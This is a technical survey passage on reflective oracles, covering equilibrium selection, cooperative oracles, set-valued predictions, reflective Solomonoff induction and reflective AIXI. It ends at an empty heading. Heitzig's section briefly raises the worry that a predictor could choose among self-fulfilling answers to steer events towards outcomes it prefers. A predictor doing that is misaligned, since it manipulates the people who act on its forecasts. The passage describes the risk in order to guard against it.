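Any rule for choosing an equilibrium can also make behavior change abruptly. Suppose an outsider pays each agent a bonus t for playing action 1, or collects a fine if t is negative, and we rescale the utilities to stay between 0 and 1. Both agents always play 1 if t is above 0.5, and both always play 0 if t is below −1. Between these values, there are three equilibria. Behavior has to jump at some value of t under any rule, because the probability of action 1 in the mixed equilibrium falls from 1 to 0 as t rises, so that equilibrium can't gradually take the agents from always playing 0 to always playing 1.

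*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* points out that, in general, no continuous function maps the numerical parameters of machines to a reflective oracle. This makes it hard to analyze decisions where an agent's policy affects which oracle is selected. To address this, the post draws the whole oracle at random, so the answers to different queries can be correlated. Each answer only has to be correct conditional on the oracle giving it.

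In the coordination game, a coin toss could decide whether both agents play 1 or both play 0. An agent that receives the answer 1 can infer that the other agent received it too, so playing 1 is its best response. Each agent gets 0.75 on average. These random oracles correspond exactly to correlated equilibria, in which players follow recommendations from a common random source. Any weighted mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so both agents could play 1 together with any probability from 0 to 1, and otherwise both play 0. This leaves even more solutions to choose from than before. The post restricts the construction to finitely many machines that always halt, and it excludes the liar by not letting a query depend on the distribution of its own answer.

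### Agents that look for joint improvements

Stuart Armstrong's 2015 post *Reflective oracles and superationality* changes the agents instead of the oracle. Superrationality is the idea that identical reasoners should expect to choose alike, and should therefore cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players cooperate with probabilities p and q, and have utilities 2q − p and 2p − q respectively. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so agents that choose best responses both defect and get 0, although both would get 1 by cooperating.

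Armstrong's first agent, LP (for "locally Pareto"), uses the oracle to estimate both players' probabilities to within a small error δ. It then checks whether a small shift by both players towards some pair of actions would make both better off. If so, it plays its own action from that pair with a small probability ε, much larger than δ, and follows its estimated probabilities the rest of the time. If not, it always follows its estimated probabilities.

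For example, suppose the oracle's answers imply that two LP agents each cooperate with probability 0.4. A joint shift towards cooperation would help both, so each agent actually cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.6ε. This contradicts the oracle's answers, so 0.4 is not a solution. The same argument applies until at least one agent cooperates almost all the time. The outcome is then very close to a Pareto optimum, where no change can help one agent without hurting the other.

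However, LP also cooperates with a program that always defects, and gets −1. Armstrong therefore makes the agent defect if its expected utility is clearly below what it can guarantee by defecting. Two copies of this modified agent reach a nearly Pareto-optimal outcome in which neither does noticeably worse than under mutual defection. With the utilities above, their payoffs could be 1 each or 0 and 1.5, depending on the oracle. An agent can insist on a larger share, but if both insist on 1.2, both defect, because their payoffs can't add up to more than 2.

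LP can also get stuck when only a large joint change would help. In Armstrong's Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. If both hunt hare, a small joint shift towards stag makes both worse off, so two LP agents can keep hunting hare. Armstrong suggests an agent that raises its probability of hunting stag whenever it is below 3/8. Above 3/8, further joint shifts towards stag help both players, so two such agents end up hunting stag together. To reach the same result with an LP agent, the agent would have to raise its own probability to 3/4. Against a program that always hunts hare, it would then average 3/4 instead of the 3 it could get by hunting hare.

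The coordination game has the same difficulty. If both agents play 1 with probability s, each gets s² + 0.5(1 − s)² on average. This falls from 0.5 as s rises from 0 to 1/3, then rises, but exceeds 0.5 only when s is above 2/3. Two LP agents therefore have the same three solutions, to within the error δ, as agents that choose best responses.

Armstrong's last agent uses a source of randomness that both players can see, and moves towards the best joint outcomes however far away they are. Two copies of it would have to play 1 in the coordination game. But the same rule makes the agent always play 1 against a program that always plays 0, so it gets nothing. Armstrong sees a general trend that agents that do better against some opponents do worse against others.

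### Cooperative oracles

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposes choosing a better oracle and leaving the agents as they are. Each machine gets a utility function, perhaps in a comment in its source code, and we choose a reflective oracle that is as good as possible for the machines. In the coordination game, both agents then play 1. If each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma is programmed to cooperate with the same probability as the other, any shared probability from 0 to 1 is a solution, and a cooperative oracle makes both always cooperate. The oracle cannot change the agents' programs, so agents that choose best responses still defect.

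Ordinary Pareto optimality is useless for this purpose. For every machine with a utility function, there is another with the opposite utility function, so every change hurts some machine and every oracle is Pareto optimal. Garrabrant's solution is to ignore spectators. One player depends on another if its program or utility function refers to the other's output, directly or through other players. A change is a stratified Pareto improvement for a player if it meets three conditions:

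- The player gains.
- Nobody on whom the player depends loses.
- Only the player and those who depend on it change their actions.

With finitely many players, an outcome that allows no such improvement always exists. To find one, we take a group of players who depend only on each other, choose a Pareto-optimal outcome for them, fix their actions, and repeat with the remaining players. For example, suppose a spectator wants both prisoners to do badly. The prisoners don't depend on the spectator, so we choose their outcome first, and they cooperate.

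Another post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series uses the same approach for bargaining. Each player specifies which outcomes it considers fair, in the sense that nobody is exploiting it, and the procedure selects a Pareto-optimal outcome among those that all players accept. In one example, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks it deserves 1.1 while the other gets 0.8. For every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1, it requires the other's payoff to fall 0.1 further below 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each player

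u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), so u ≈ 0.77.

The players lose some of the gains from cooperation because their demands conflict, but they don't end up defecting as Armstrong's greedy agents do.

This procedure doesn't always select a single outcome. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other rejects only outcomes in which it gets less than its opponent. The second player may then cooperate with any probability. All these outcomes are Pareto optimal, and in the post, the choice among them is arbitrary.

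The definition of dependence causes a more serious problem. A commenter on *Cooperative Oracles Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* supposes that the hostile spectator must give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to one prisoner or the other. Each prisoner now depends on the spectator, so the spectator's losses count, and every outcome in which the prisoners cooperate with equal probability is optimal again. Garrabrant agreed with the objection and had no solution.

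With infinitely many players, there may be no stratified optimum. The post describes an endless line of players, each of which wants to output 1 as often as possible. Each player must output 1 half as often as the player before it, unless the player before it never outputs 1, in which case it can choose freely. In every solution, some player and everyone before it never output 1. If that player always outputs 1 instead, it gains, and only later players can lose. Since it doesn't depend on later players, this change is a stratified Pareto improvement, so every solution can be improved.

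Garrabrant therefore also accepts limits of stratified optima, and proves that such an outcome always exists. In the example, it may be the one in which no agent ever outputs 1.

These results concern outcomes of games, and Garrabrant stopped the series before the planned post defining cooperative oracles and proving that they exist. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* reports a version of the existence proof for oracles. But its method for building an oracle that produces a given outcome requires each player's strategy to vary continuously with the others' strategies, and best responses don't. This doesn't matter in the coordination game, where each of the three solutions already has an oracle.

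The players might also find a good solution without a specially chosen oracle. *Distributed Cooperation* divides the possible strategies into small cells and has players rule out the cells they like least, round by round, until one is left. The procedure judges each cell by the payoffs at its midpoint. A commenter pointed out that three players could end up with payoffs of 2, 2 and 3 even if another cell contained a point worth 100, 100 and 3. If that cell's midpoint gives the third player 2.9999999, the cell doesn't count as an improvement, because the third player gets slightly less than 3. Smaller cells don't remove the problem. The author agreed and proposed a weaker goal, an outcome where no alternative would make every player better off by more than a small margin.

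### Answers that are sets

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) considers predictors whose answers people read and act on. These predictors are not reflective oracles, but their questions can also have several self-consistent answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. An answer of 0.1 discourages her and her investors enough to make it accurate, while an answer of 0.9 encourages them enough to make that accurate. An answer of 0.8 is also self-consistent, but unstable. Heitzig is less worried about the answer's influence than about the predictor's freedom to choose it. An AI system built only to predict could learn to pick the answer that leads to the outcome it prefers, and so become an agent.

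He proposes reporting a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set C, and f(∅) its probability if the oracle declines to answer. It isn't enough to require that f(C) belong to C. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy this, and neither contains the other, so the oracle would still have to choose. Heitzig instead requires

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

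A reader may narrow the answer to any part C′ and act on that. The equation ensures that C contains exactly the probabilities that can result.

The right-hand side defines an operator F that maps each set C of probabilities to another set, F(C), and adding probabilities to C never removes any from F(C). The sets of probabilities, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice, meaning every collection of them has a smallest set containing them all and a largest set contained in them all. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F has a least fixed point, a solution contained in every other solution. The oracle reports this set. If announcements don't affect the event, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

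The drawback is that the answer is vaguer or omits some possibilities. Heitzig computes an example in which the startup succeeds with probability 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. The least solution consists of an interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because repeated predictions that start from 0.4 drift down to 0.1. Heitzig also defines an even-handed version, the smallest solution that contains all the self-consistent single answers. In this example, it is the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90. He calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision, so it is left to the designer rather than the oracle.

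We can apply his rule to the coordination game by asking how likely an agent is to play 1. Suppose agents respond to the midpoint of an announced interval and toss fair coins when there is no announcement. If we allow only intervals as answers, the least solution runs from 1/2 to 1, and any agent that receives it plays 1. If the agents played 1 with probability 0.2 without an announcement, the least solution would run from 0 to 0.2, and both would play 0. In both cases, the even-handed answer is the whole interval from 0 to 1, which gives the agents no information about what to do.

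## Reflective Solomonoff induction

Agents that choose with a single oracle query already have a program for their world, while an agent without such a program has to learn from experience. Solomonoff's predictor does this for computable worlds, but its guarantee of learning to predict accurately fails when the world contains the predictor. With a reflective oracle, a similar predictor can be one of its own hypotheses, and the guarantee covers worlds that contain it.

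### The gap that deterministic oracles leave

Ordinary Solomonoff induction needs more computing power than the sources it predicts, and giving both sides the same deterministic oracle does not close this gap. If a source could compute the predictor's probabilities, it could output whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability.

In the ordinary theory, the gap arises because the mixture ξ includes leaky semimeasures, so a program can approximate ξ's values only from below. A forecast is a ratio of two such values, ξ(σ1)/ξ(σ). If the current approximations are 0.02 and 0.04, the ratio is 1/2, but a later increase in the first would raise it and one in the second would lower it. The program can never determine how far the ratio still has to move, or in which direction.

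### The reflective class

Once we fix a reflective oracle O, every program text has a completed measure, which leaks no probability. Leike and colleagues define the reflective class as the set of these completed measures for all machines with access to O. A list of all program texts is therefore also a list of the class. A program with access to the oracle can find any member's forecasts to any precision by binary search.

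As in Solomonoff's mixture, each measure ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), but K(ν) is now the length of the shortest description of a machine whose completion is ν. No description may be the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. The remaining step is to find a predictor in the class that dominates this weighted sum.

Fallenstein and colleagues gave the first construction in 2015, in a paper on Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Their predictor draws a machine at random according to the weights and computes the probability that the machine's completed version would have produced the string so far. It accepts the machine with that probability and otherwise draws again. After accepting a machine, it runs the completed version to output the next bit.

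For example, suppose the only hypotheses are two machines, each with weight 1/2. One always outputs 1, and the other tosses a fair coin. After the string 11, the predictor always accepts the first machine when it is drawn, but accepts the second with probability 1/4. It therefore ends up with the first machine 80% of the time, and the next bit is 1 with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which agrees with Bayes' rule.

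The method needs weights that a program can compute to any chosen precision. A commenter on *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that it fails for 2^(−K), which a program can approximate only from below, by finding shorter descriptions. A program can still draw machines with these weights, but some draws hang. Suppose a draw hangs with probability 0.1, and the weighted sum gives the string so far a probability of 0.001. Each attempt is a hundred times more likely to hang than to produce an accepted machine. The predictor therefore outputs a bit only about 1% of the time, and the oracle can choose almost the whole forecast arbitrarily.

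### A predictor that divides by its own forecasts

Leike and colleagues avoided random draws by defining the forecasts with a formula, which Wyeth and colleagues later turned into an explicit program Q. Let ξ^O be the completed measure of Q. Given a string σ, Q outputs the next bit a with probability

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(σa) / ξ^O(σ),

where the sum runs over all measures ν in the class.

The formula includes Q's own completed measure, but only for the string σ that Q has already received. Q obtains its own text by quining, then finds ξ^O(σ) by querying the oracle for Q's forecasts of each earlier bit and multiplying them. Q never runs itself, so there is no regress. This also solves the problem with the ratio, because Q can compute the denominator to any precision. As Q adds more measures to the numerator, its approximations to the whole fraction can only rise towards the true value.

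Q needs only approximations from below to produce outputs with the right probabilities. It picks a random point between 0 and 1 and, as its approximations rise, assigns more of the interval to output 0 or output 1. When the point falls in an assigned part, Q outputs the corresponding bit. If it never does, Q runs forever, and the oracle divides the probability of this happening between the two outputs.

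Suppose the class contained only the two hypotheses from before, with weight 1/2 for the machine that always outputs 1 and weight 1/4 for the fair coin. At the start, Q outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, outputs 0 with probability 1/8, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle can therefore set the completed forecast for 1 anywhere from 5/8 to 7/8. Say it chooses 3/4. If the first bit is 1, Q divides by 3/4 at the next step, so it outputs 1 with probability (9/16)/(3/4) = 3/4 and 0 with probability (1/16)/(3/4) = 1/12. The completed forecast for a second 1 is then at least 3/4, which gives

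ξ^O(11) ≥ 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/16.

This lower bound equals the weighted sum's probability for 11. The same calculation works for every string. Completion never lowers a forecast, and the denominator cancels when we multiply by ξ^O(σ), so ξ^O(σa) is at least the weighted sum's value for σa. Therefore ξ^O dominates every measure in the class. It also belongs to the class, because it is the completed measure of the program Q.

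Q's forecasts may still differ from a Bayesian's. If we rescaled the two weights to add up to 1, the first forecast would be 5/6 instead of 3/4. Wyeth and colleagues note that Q dominates the weighted sum but may not complete it. If the weights add up to 1 from the start, the weighted sum is itself in the class and Q is unnecessary.

### Predicting a source that does the opposite

With a reflective oracle, a machine D can attempt to implement the earlier source, which outputs whichever bit the predictor gives lower probability. D queries whether ξ^O's forecast for 1 is above 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. D is in the class, so the predictor must learn to predict it. According to Fallenstein and colleagues, the solution is a forecast of 1/2.

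Dominance limits how often the predictor's forecast can differ from 1/2. Whenever it does, the oracle's answer is certain, so D outputs a bit to which D assigns probability 1 and the predictor assigns less than 1/2. The predictor's loss at that step therefore exceeds D's by more than one bit. When the forecast is exactly 1/2, the predictor loses one bit and D's expected loss is at most one bit, so the predictor doesn't reduce its disadvantage on average. If we can describe D in 300 bits, the predictor's total expected loss exceeds D's by at most 300 bits. The forecast can therefore differ from 1/2 fewer than 300 times on average, however long the sequence is. At the remaining steps, the oracle randomizes, and its answers must approach fair coin tosses.

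### Hypotheses built from the predictor's forecasts

Kusum's results, from a fellowship report that was not peer reviewed, build on a more general version of this fact. If a program can compute a measure's forecasts from those of ξ^O, that measure is also in the reflective class. The proof simulates the program and uses the oracle to approximate the forecasts it needs by binary search. Repeated searches may give slightly different approximations, so the simulation stores each number and reuses it if the program needs it again.

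We can therefore edit some of ξ^O's forecasts by a computable rule and treat the result as a new hypothesis. Let K be the number of bits needed to describe the edits. By dominance, the predictor's total loss exceeds the edited version's by at most K + C bits, where C depends on the predictor and the coding conventions but not on the edits. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the edited version usually falls outside the class because the original forecasts are only limit computable.

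### Every even bit repeats the previous bit

Such hypotheses are useful when a rule covers only part of the data. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence that no program can produce. A predictor should learn to predict the even-numbered bits, but ordinary dominance doesn't guarantee this.

We could compare the predictor with the hypothesis that odd bits are fair coin tosses and each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. On 1,000 pairs of bits, this hypothesis loses 1,000 bits on the odd positions and nothing on the even ones. Dominance limits the predictor's total loss to 1,000 bits plus a constant, but it doesn't limit the loss on the even positions separately. If the odd bits are partly predictable and the predictor loses only 600 bits on them, it could lose 400 bits on the even positions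 without exceeding the limit.

As Kusum recounts, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the ordinary Solomonoff semimeasure can fail in this way. They used the semimeasure's predictions to choose the odd bits so that, at infinitely many even positions, it gives the correct bit a probability that stays clearly below 1. They also showed that a normalized version, whose predicted probabilities add up to 1 at each step, learns every computable rule of this kind.

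For the reflective predictor, we can use a better comparison. Let ν copy ξ^O's forecast at every odd position, and predict the previous bit with certainty at every even position. The rule is short, and ν is in the class. At odd positions, both have exactly the same loss, so these terms cancel. At even positions, ν loses nothing. The predictor's total loss on the even bits therefore satisfies

Σ −log₂ ξ^O(correct even bit | earlier bits) ≤ K + C.

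The infinite sum on the left-hand side is finite, so the probability of the correct even bit must approach 1. This holds for every sequence that follows the rule, even if an adversary who knows all the forecasts picks the odd bits.

If K + C is 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability below 1/2 at most 99 times. Each probability below 0.9 adds at least 0.152 bits of log loss, so the predictor can give the correct even bit such a probability at most 657 times.

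### Models that give a range of probabilities

A rule may also leave the probability of a bit partly open. For example, it might limit the probability that the next bit is 1 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some situations and set no limits in others. Kusum calls such a rule an incomplete model. It consists of two computable functions, l and u, which give a lower and an upper limit on the probability of 1 after each string. Where the rule leaves the probability fully open, the limits are 0 and 1. Many sources can satisfy the same limits, and the true source doesn't have to be computable. One application is a classification task in which the labels depend on the inputs in a regular way, but an adversary chooses the inputs.

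Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the interval that the model allows, with dₜ = 0 if the forecast lies inside. Kusum proves that for every source that satisfies the limits,

2E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where E is the average over sequences from the true source and K is the number of bits needed to describe both limits. The sum is finite with probability 1, so the distance converges to zero.

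The proof uses a hypothesis that moves each forecast to the nearest point in the allowed interval. By closure, this hypothesis is in the class, so its total advantage over the predictor is at most (K + C) ln 2 in natural logarithms. It remains to show that each correction adds enough to this advantage on average.

Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and the predictor's forecast is 0.5. The corrected forecast is 0.6, so dₜ = 0.1. If the true probability is 0.7, the average gain from the correction is

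0.7 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.061.

The gain is smallest, about 0.0201, when the true probability is 0.6, the end of the interval nearest the forecast. This is just above 2dₜ² = 0.02. Kusum shows that the smallest gain always occurs at this end, and by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, it is never below 2dₜ². Adding up the gains gives the theorem.

For the rule about even bits, the hypothesis is the same ν as before. At even positions, both limits equal the previous bit, so ν predicts that bit with certainty. At odd positions, the limits are 0 and 1, so ν keeps the predictor's forecast. The error dₜ is therefore zero at odd positions, and at even positions it is 1 minus the probability the predictor gives to the correct bit. We can treat the actual sequence as coming from a source that produces it with certainty, so the average is over that one sequence.

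The theorem also limits the number of large errors. Each error above ε adds more than ε² to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most (K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²). With K + C = 100 bits and ε = 0.1, this is

100 · 0.6931 / (2 · 0.01) ≈ 3,466.

The direct argument for the even bits gave a limit of 657. The general argument gives a weaker limit here because it counts an error of 0.1 as a loss of only 0.02, while the actual loss from giving the correct bit a probability of 0.9 is 0.105 in natural logarithms. In the example with a range of probabilities, the two losses were almost equal, so counting errors this way weakens the limit only slightly when the true probabilities are moderate.

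A limit on the number of errors doesn't restrict when they occur, so the predictor could make a large error after hundreds of good forecasts. The 100-bit figure is only an illustration, since Kusum doesn't estimate C and no algorithm can compute K in general.

Kusum extends the theorem to events over several future bits, such as whether the next eight bits contain a 1. The proof divides the sequence into blocks of eight and repeats the argument for each of the eight possible starting positions. For m bits, the limit becomes m(K + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + C) ln 2, where ⌈log₂ m⌉ is the number of bits needed to specify the starting position. With K + C = 100, the limit on the expected number of errors above 0.1 rises to about 28,600 for eight bits.

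The interval theorem also covers rules that give an exact probability at selected positions. If such a rule applies infinitely often, the predictor's forecasts at those positions converge to the rule's probabilities with probability 1. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether the normalized ordinary predictor also learns such rules. That question remains open because Kusum's proof requires the hypotheses to have access to the predictor's forecasts. The normalized ordinary predictor already learns rules that completely determine the selected bits, so for those rules the oracle's main benefits are a simpler proof and an explicit bound on the errors.

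### Calibration on every sequence

A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the bits it predicts to be 1 with probability 0.7 turn out to be 1. Bayesian predictors are usually calibrated only with probability 1 according to their own beliefs, but Kusum proves a version of calibration for ξ^O that holds on every sequence.

Suppose the predictor repeatedly forecasts 0.7, but only 60% of those bits are 1. Consider a hypothesis that lowers these forecasts to 0.616 and copies all the others. Each time the bit is 1, the hypothesis loses about 0.184 bits relative to the predictor, and each time it is 0, it gains about 0.356 bits. Its average gain is

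0.4 · 0.356 − 0.6 · 0.184 ≈ 0.032 bits.

By dominance, the total gain can't exceed K + C. If K + C is 100 bits, the error can persist for at most about 3,100 of these forecasts.

The general proof covers forecasts near 0.7 as well as exactly 0.7. It gives each forecast p a weight w(p) between 0 and 1, where w must be computable and therefore continuous. Each hypothesis multiplies the probability of each possible bit x by 1 + y·w(p)(x − p), where y is a small positive or negative number. If forecasts in some range are persistently too high or too low, one of these hypotheses gains without limit. So as long as the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average difference between the bits and the forecasts converges to zero.

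The weights have to fade out gradually at the ends of a range. There is a sequence whose next bit is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. No machine with the oracle can produce it, because the machine would need to tell a forecast of exactly 1/2 from one slightly below it. Every forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 is followed by a 0, and infinitely many forecasts are at least 1/2, since otherwise the sequence would eventually be all 1s and the predictor would learn this. A sharp cutoff at 1/2 would therefore show a permanent error. Gradual weights avoid this because the forecasts above 1/2 get so close to 1/2 that their total weight stays finite.

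### Recovering the class from one predictor

Closure implies that every measure computable from ξ^O's forecasts is in the reflective class. Dominance alone doesn't guarantee the converse, that every measure in the class is computable from those forecasts, for measures in general. Kusum shows that for any predictor that gives every string a positive probability, there is a measure that always stays within a factor of two of the predictor but cannot be computed from the predictor's forecasts.

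The construction starts with an infinite bit sequence that no program can compute, even given the predictor's forecasts. It hides the nth bit in the forecast that follows n − 1 ones and a zero, doubling the odds of a 1 if the hidden bit is 1 and halving them if it is 0. Anyone who knew both the original and altered forecasts could recover the hidden sequence. Each altered forecast comes immediately after the first zero, so at most one forecast changes along any sequence being predicted, and the probability of that sequence changes by at most a factor of two.

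Kusum uses the same strings to build a dominant predictor from which the whole class can be computed. Each pair of a machine and an input gets a number n. If the machine's completed probability of 1 on that input is p, the new predictor's forecast after n − 1 ones and a zero is 1/3 + p/3. For example, if pair 57 has p = 0.8, the forecast after 56 ones and a zero is 0.6, and we can recover p as 3 · 0.6 − 1 = 0.8. After any other string, the new predictor makes the same forecast as ξ^O.

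The new predictor is still in the class, because a machine with the oracle can compute all these forecasts. It assigns every string at least a third of the probability that ξ^O does, so its total log loss on any sequence is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, higher. But the altered forecasts are useless as predictions, because they depend on the numbering of machines and not on the data. Recovering a measure can also require forecasts for strings that never occur.

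Kusum leaves open whether ξ^O contains enough information to compute the whole class, and whether any dominant predictor in the class lacks this information. The measure with the hidden sequence doesn't settle the second question, because it may lie outside the class.

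## Reflective AIXI and optimal policies

A Solomonoff predictor forecasts a sequence without acting on it. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so it needs a separate forecast for each action and a way to compare rewards now with rewards later. Reflective AIXI combines a mixture over the reflective class with this kind of planning. Leike and colleagues proved that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out the resulting policy exactly.

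### Environments and values

At each step t, the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. The history h lists all actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history, and an environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept after each history and action.

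A discount function gives step t the weight γₜ. The weights have a finite sum, and Γₜ is the total weight of step t and all later steps. The value of an action is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best actions afterwards:

V(h, a) = Σ ν(e | h, a) · (γₜ · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V(h, a, e)) / Γₜ.

The sum runs over all percepts e, and V(h, a, e) is the value of the best next action after the longer history. Dividing by Γₜ keeps values between 0 and 1.

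Suppose each step has half the weight of the step before. An action's value is then half the expected reward now plus half the expected value of what follows. Say action α pays 0.4 now and lets the agent earn 1 at every later step, while action β pays 1 now and 0.28 at every later step. Then

V(α) = 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.70 and V(β) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.28 = 0.64.

An optimal policy takes only highest-value actions after every history, including histories that the policy itself would never produce.

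### The agent's mixture

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are oracle machines that take the history and the latest action as input and output the next percept in binary. The oracle completes the probability of each bit. Each environment has a prior weight, such as 2^(−K), which the agent updates according to how well the environment predicted the percepts, given the actions.

The agent's actions are never evidence about which environment it is in. Suppose two environments have equal weight, and action α yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. Choosing α leaves the weights equal. If the agent then receives a reward of 1, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

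The self-referential construction used for reflective Solomonoff induction turns this mixture into an environment ξ that belongs to the class and dominates every member of it. Reflective AIXI is an agent that follows an optimal policy for ξ. If the true environment is in the class, the policy's value under ξ converges with probability 1 to its value in the true environment. This guarantee doesn't cover policies that the agent doesn't follow.

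### Computing the values

For a fixed number of steps, a program can compute values by expectimax. It starts at the last step and works backwards, averaging over percepts and choosing the best action at each step. It finds the percept probabilities to any precision by binary search, using queries to the oracle.

Because the future is endless, the program stops after m steps. The omitted rewards would add between 0 and Γₜ₊ₘ/Γₜ to the value. The upper bound shrinks to zero as m grows, so the program can compute the value to any precision. When the weights halve at each step, the bound is 2^(−m), which is below 0.001 after ten steps. The program must be able to compute the totals Γₜ as well as the separate weights. From the weights alone, it could approximate each total only from below, so it could not compute how much reward the omitted steps might add.

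In the example, a five-step calculation shows that V(α) is between about 0.669 and 0.700 and V(β) is between about 0.631 and 0.663, so α is better. With four steps, the two ranges overlap.

Suppose β's later rewards are 0.4 instead of 0.28, so both actions have value 0.70. The ranges then overlap however far ahead the program computes, and an agent that waits for them to separate never acts. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, computing the values very precisely doesn't resolve ties. An agent could stop at a chosen precision and take the action that looks better, but that action might be slightly worse.

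### One query chooses the action

The solution is the same kind of query that an agent with a reflective oracle uses for a single decision. Let T be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2.

For a single decision, the comparison machine could run the world program once for each action. Here the rewards also depend on the agent's later choices, so T computes the values by expectimax. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and computes the formula more and more precisely until it is clear which is larger. It outputs 1 if the random number is smaller. When the actions tie, the formula equals 1/2, but T still halts with probability 1 because the random number has probability zero of being exactly 1/2.

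The agent asks the oracle whether T, run on the current history, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. It takes α if the answer is 1 and β if the answer is 0. If α has value 0.70 and β has value 0.64, T outputs 1 with probability (0.06 + 1)/2 = 0.53. This is above 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1, and the agent takes α. As before, the agent always takes the better action, and in a tie either action is optimal.

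Every environment in the reflective class provably has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can carry out. Since ξ is in the class, this result applies to reflective AIXI. When there are more than two actions, the agent compares them in pairs, as in a single decision.

### Ties and randomness

The policy is random only at ties, where the probability of α is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, since we could put the actions in a fixed order and always take the first optimal one. But Leike and colleagues note that programs with access to the oracle typically cannot compute such policies.

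For reflective AIXI, we can show this by adapting Leike and Hutter's proof that ordinary AIXI is uncomputable. Suppose a program with the oracle could compute a deterministic policy π that is optimal for ξ. The class would then contain an environment μ that runs π and compares its actions with the agent's. The reward is 0 as long as they match, and 1 at every step from the first mismatch onward.

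An agent that follows π in μ always receives reward 0, so the value that ξ assigns to π must converge to 0. But μ has some positive prior weight w, and its posterior weight never falls below w because μ predicts every percept with certainty. Under ξ, deviating from π therefore always has a value of at least w. Since π is optimal for ξ, its value must also be at least w, which contradicts the convergence to 0.

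The one-query policy avoids the contradiction because μ's run of the policy gets its own answers from the oracle. When the agent's actions tie, μ's run and the agent's own run can differ. A similar argument shows that, with probability 1, the runs eventually differ, and the agent then receives 1 at every step.

### How ordinary AIXI compares

Leike and Hutter give two reasons why ordinary AIXI is so hard to compute. One is that it has to break ties. A machine with a halting oracle can confirm that one limit computable value is larger than another, but it cannot in general confirm that two such values are equal.

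The other is that an environment can end, because AIXI's hypotheses may stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition of value counts only futures that continue forever. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the original definition, α has value 0, so the agent takes β. Leike and Hutter give a recursive definition that counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent takes α.

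The table shows the results they proved for agents with an infinite future and the result for reflective AIXI. The "universal machine" is the programming language that determines the prior weights.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AIXI, original definition | Not limit computable for some universal machines | Not limit computable for some universal machines and some ε |
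| Ordinary AIXI, recursive definition | Not computable, but at most one halting oracle beyond limit computable | Limit computable |
| Optimal agent in a known computable environment that never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| Reflective AIXI with a limit-computable oracle | Limit computable | Limit computable |

The claim that AIXI is not limit computable therefore depends on the original definition. Under the recursive definition, Leike and Hutter state the corresponding result for optimal policies in particular environments, but not for AIXI itself. That result assumes a fixed rule for breaking ties between actions.

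Reflective AIXI avoids both difficulties. The oracle breaks ties without detecting them. It also supplies a percept even when the environment's program hangs, so a completed environment never ends and the two definitions of value agree. The probability of each action is the probability that the oracle gives a particular answer, so it is limit computable if the oracle is.

Ordinary AIXI and reflective AIXI have different hypothesis classes, though both contain every computable environment that never ends. Only ordinary AIXI considers environments that may end, and only reflective AIXI considers environments that use the oracle.

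Leike and Hutter also argue that a near-optimal policy loses little, since ε can shrink towards zero over time. The improvement in computability is therefore modest. More importantly, reflective AIXI can appear in its own hypotheses, while the near-optimal version of ordinary AIXI is still too powerful to do so.

### From the 2015 definition to a proof

Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective AIXI by analogy with their predictor in their 2015 paper on Solomonoff induction. In a talk that July, they said that a reflective AIXI roughly plays a Nash equilibrium if it learns that it shares its world with other reflective AIXIs.

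According to Leike and colleagues, the 2015 paper stated without proof that a program with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy. They proved this in 2016 for agents with two actions.

Wyeth and colleagues later gave the missing construction of T and extended the proof to any finite number of actions. In their basic version, the oracle completes only actions, so a program with access to the oracle must already be able to estimate the environment's probabilities. An oracle that also completes percepts removes this restriction.

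### Other agents are inside the model, but the agent's own choice is not

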